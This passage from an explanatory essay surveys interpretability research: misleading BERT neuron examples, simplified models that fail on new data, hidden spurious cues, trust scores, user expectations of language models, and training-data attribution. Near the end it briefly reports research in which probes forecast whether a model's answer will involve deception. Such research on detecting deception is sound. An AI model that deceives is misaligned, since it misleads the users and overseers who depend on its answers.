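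BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as a wartime air battle, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only the Quora examples would have had good reason to think the neuron represented songs.

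Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out how common this was. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of all the neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

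In Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation, sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the most extreme sentences differ between collections. The pattern is real within one collection, but it is little help in predicting what the most extreme sentences in another will have in common.

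The recommended remedy is to test an interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this. It draws its examples from The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, and each set of examples includes at least two of those kinds. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. The 2021 result is about BERT, and the share of misleading neurons may be quite different in newer models.

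### Simplified accounts that stop working

Unless someone updates the loan model, its full rule applies to farmers as much as to employees. But the shorter version that a person has learned may stop working. An officer who believes that approval requires an income of at least 30 plus one and a half times the applicant's debt would correctly predict the capped model's decision for every salaried applicant, but not for the farmer.

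Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the lists of numbers the network used to find the matching bracket, and checked how often the simplified network made the same prediction as the original.

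With only four numbers in each list, the simplified network agreed with the original almost every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect, so a person who studied the simplified network would have underestimated the original. Another simplification let the network look back at only one bracket at a time. It matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where the original's accuracy was about 75% and the simplified network's was slightly higher, so a person who studied it would have overestimated the original there.

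The gap also appeared in larger networks that Friedman and colleagues trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data does not always reduce agreement.

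Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to build it. In the bracket task, it kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which often sufficed for familiar cases. Including unfamiliar data when building the simplification might help, but a feature that matters for generalisation could still vary too little to be kept. They compare this with research on the retina, where some cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Researchers could never have learned what those cells do from experiments with simple bars and grids.

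All of these networks were small, and the study included no human learners. The comparison with people is still reasonable, because anyone who learns from a few examples must also leave something out.

### Cues that the examples do not contain

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer. The traces of compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs are one example. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a cue to someone who does not know about it.

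In one task, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to all the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the output to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also trained networks without this flaw, for which the figure was below 10%.

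One kind of explanation ranked the training images by their influence on the result for a new X-ray. When the new X-ray had a tag, the top-ranked images for a defective network included more with tags. When it had no tag, a statistical test found no difference between the two networks in how often the top-ranked images matched the X-ray's true class. The examples could therefore expose the cue only if someone chose a tagged X-ray and noticed that the top-ranked images also had tags. An engineer at a hospital that does not use tags would have no tagged X-ray to choose.

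These rankings were approximate. Adebayo and colleagues computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so some of the failure may come from the imperfect imitation.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been warned about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

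| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Seeing training images made people without a warning more cautious about both models, so it did not help them tell the two apart. Heat maps did a little better, but a rating of 3 is only neutral. People rejected the defective model only when they had a warning and saw the concept test. This test measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as a set of images with tags, so it works only for cues someone has thought of.

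*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations on this task and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Neither result removes the need for varied test cases. A lender worried about hidden cues should examine applications from every branch, including ones that look ordinary.

### Warnings that a case is unfamiliar

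Even if past cases do not show what a model will do with a farmer, they can at least show that the farmer is unlike anyone in the records, or that the model's decision is inconsistent with the most similar cases.

The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, does the second of these. It first removes a share of the most isolated training cases in each class, which may be outliers. It then computes

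trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

A score well below 1 is a warning, because the case is closer to some other class than to the one the model chose.

Suppose only two borrowers remain in the lender's file after the first step. One had an income of 60 and a debt of 10, and repaid the loan. The other had an income of 57 and a debt of 16, and defaulted. Approving an applicant counts as predicting that they will repay, and refusing one counts as predicting that they will default.

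| New applicant | Loan model | Distance to repaid loan | Distance to default | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debt 11 | Approve | 1.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Income 57, debt 14 | Approve | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Farmer with income 80, debt 40 | Refuse | 36.1 | 33.2 | 1.1 |

The second applicant deserves another look because someone with nearly the same figures defaulted. The farmer's score is unremarkable, even though the nearest borrower is more than 33 away, because the score divides one distance by the other and so doesn't reflect that both are large.

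Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. This does not guarantee that the decision is right or wrong. If half of all applicants with certain figures default, even the best classifier will often be mistaken about them. "Best" also means best for the population that supplied the file, so the proof gives little assurance about farmers.

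In Jiang and colleagues' tests on five small datasets, the trust score identified both right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. The trust score made little or no difference on three collections of small images, and they call the result on a fourth, with 100 classes, essentially negative. They also describe a related method from the same year, Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours, which looks up neighbours using a network's intermediate layers. It gave better estimates of uncertainty and made networks harder to fool. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined a case's similarity to its neighbours in every class with the classifier's own output.

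To detect unfamiliar inputs, the distance itself is more useful than a ratio. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to a length of 1 and flags a new input z if

distance from z to its k-th nearest training embedding > λ

where λ is a threshold that the designers choose. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest means that a single odd training case cannot make a strange input look normal. The search takes milliseconds, even with billions of stored images.

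*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that such methods assume unfamiliar inputs are relatively far from the training data. An embedding may place them close to it. If the lender used the loan model's score as a one-number embedding, the farmer would have the same score, 40, as an employee with an income of 35 and a debt of 10, so no warning would appear. Even with raw features, these methods would also miss a farmer whose income and debt are typical of employees, because the file does not record how income varies with the harvest.

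The officer also cannot tell from a warning what the model will do. The farmer with a debt of 40 is 33.2 from the nearest borrower whichever model the lender uses, but the loan model refuses the loan and the capped model approves it. The officer learns only that the old examples are a poor guide and that someone should check the case.

### What people expect of language models

A language model produces text instead of choosing between two classes, so it has no single decision boundary to show. A developer could draw a boundary for a narrow question, such as whether the model will refuse a request, but it would not cover the many other things people ask. In practice, people see a few answers and guess what else the model can do.

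In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

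When people infer from examples what else a model can do, a better model can end up less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who asks the first model only for arithmetic gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all three subjects. If that user's questions are divided evenly among the three, a third of the answers will be wrong.

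To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict people's revised estimates, and scored the estimates against the models' actual answers. For each question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. They then rescaled the average so that 1 is perfect. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so an α of 1 means a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 means 99%.

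| Model | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% | Threshold of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the two lower thresholds and worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the reversal in these figures is small. At a threshold of 99%, nearly all the weight is on questions the model gets wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people put the chance of a correct answer on those questions at a little over 60%. People were overoptimistic about every model in the table to within about two percentage points of the same degree, which is more worrying than the small reversal.

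Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but did not recognise that stabbing someone is clearly wrong while taking away a child's games is not. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

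These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not fail on the same questions. The human tendency will probably last longer. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related mistake that researchers can make when they use language models in place of people. A model may define "metaphor" correctly and then fail to recognise one, which a 2025 paper called "potemkin understanding". A correct definition, though good evidence of what a person can do, is therefore weaker evidence of what a language model can do.

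The difficulty of a question also affects what people infer from a mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people rated a model as less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. This is sensible if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model. But a model that makes odd mistakes on easy questions may be better at hard ones than people expect.

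Explanations in words can help with some of these predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The explanations also improved the predictions of two language models. The weaker one gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, since the stronger one already predicted fairly well without explanations. The gains depended on how the researchers changed the question. Each new question was a variation of one whose answer GPT-4 had just explained, so the result does not show that explanations help with unrelated questions.

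### Tracing an answer to its training data

Examples can also show which training texts an answer draws on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the complete training data of an open language model, about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), for passages that match the model's answer word for word. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds.

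In one example, the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and a step in its calculation appeared verbatim in the training data. This gives a user some reason to doubt that the model worked out that step itself, but it does not show whether the model could solve a similar problem with different numbers. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. A model can learn a fact from texts that word it differently, and a common phrase may match thousands of documents that made no difference to the answer.

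Exact matching also fails when there is little text to match. In tests reported by *DebugLM* (2026), a standard word search never identified the source of answers to one set of questions, because the answers were too short. DebugLM instead trains the language model to name the dataset an answer came from. A developer can then see where to look for a fault, but the method requires changing how the model is trained.

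Influence functions address the causal question more directly, by estimating how the model would change if a text were added or removed. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. For example, a text that names a country and then its capital might do little to help the model complete a sentence that names the capital first. Teaching needs results like this because they identify a whole group of new inputs on which the model may do badly. The researchers found this one by comparing many texts, rather than by looking at the top few for one answer as a user might.

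Later work raised doubts about the estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason is that the calculation needs rough approximations for such large models. A more basic reason is that changing a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behaviour to match. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies have also found only a weak match between estimated influence and the effect of altering the training data.

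Newer methods may be more accurate. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts the model towards an answer and, separately, away from it, then looks for training texts that the two resulting models handle differently. It reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes such tests stricter by training models on invented facts, so that only the documents stating a fact can be its source. Repeated information and distracting documents still made the right sources harder to find. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever type supports their claim.

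Even an accurate ranking doesn't show why a text mattered. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that a text may score highly because it shares a different feature with the question, which merely tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. For instance, if a medical answer traces back to a set of patient leaflets, the model may have learned the medicine or only the style. The leaflets fit both explanations, but which one is true affects how we should expect the model to answer a question written in another style.

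Programs can benefit somewhat from a wider range of examples. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains small models to forecast a language model's internal activity before it begins to answer. As the training prompts became more varied, the forecasts improved on both familiar and unfamiliar sets of prompts, throughout the range tested. The forecasts also contained information about whether the answer would involve behaviour such as deception. But the small models read the language model's internal state for each new prompt, which a person with only a list of past answers cannot do.
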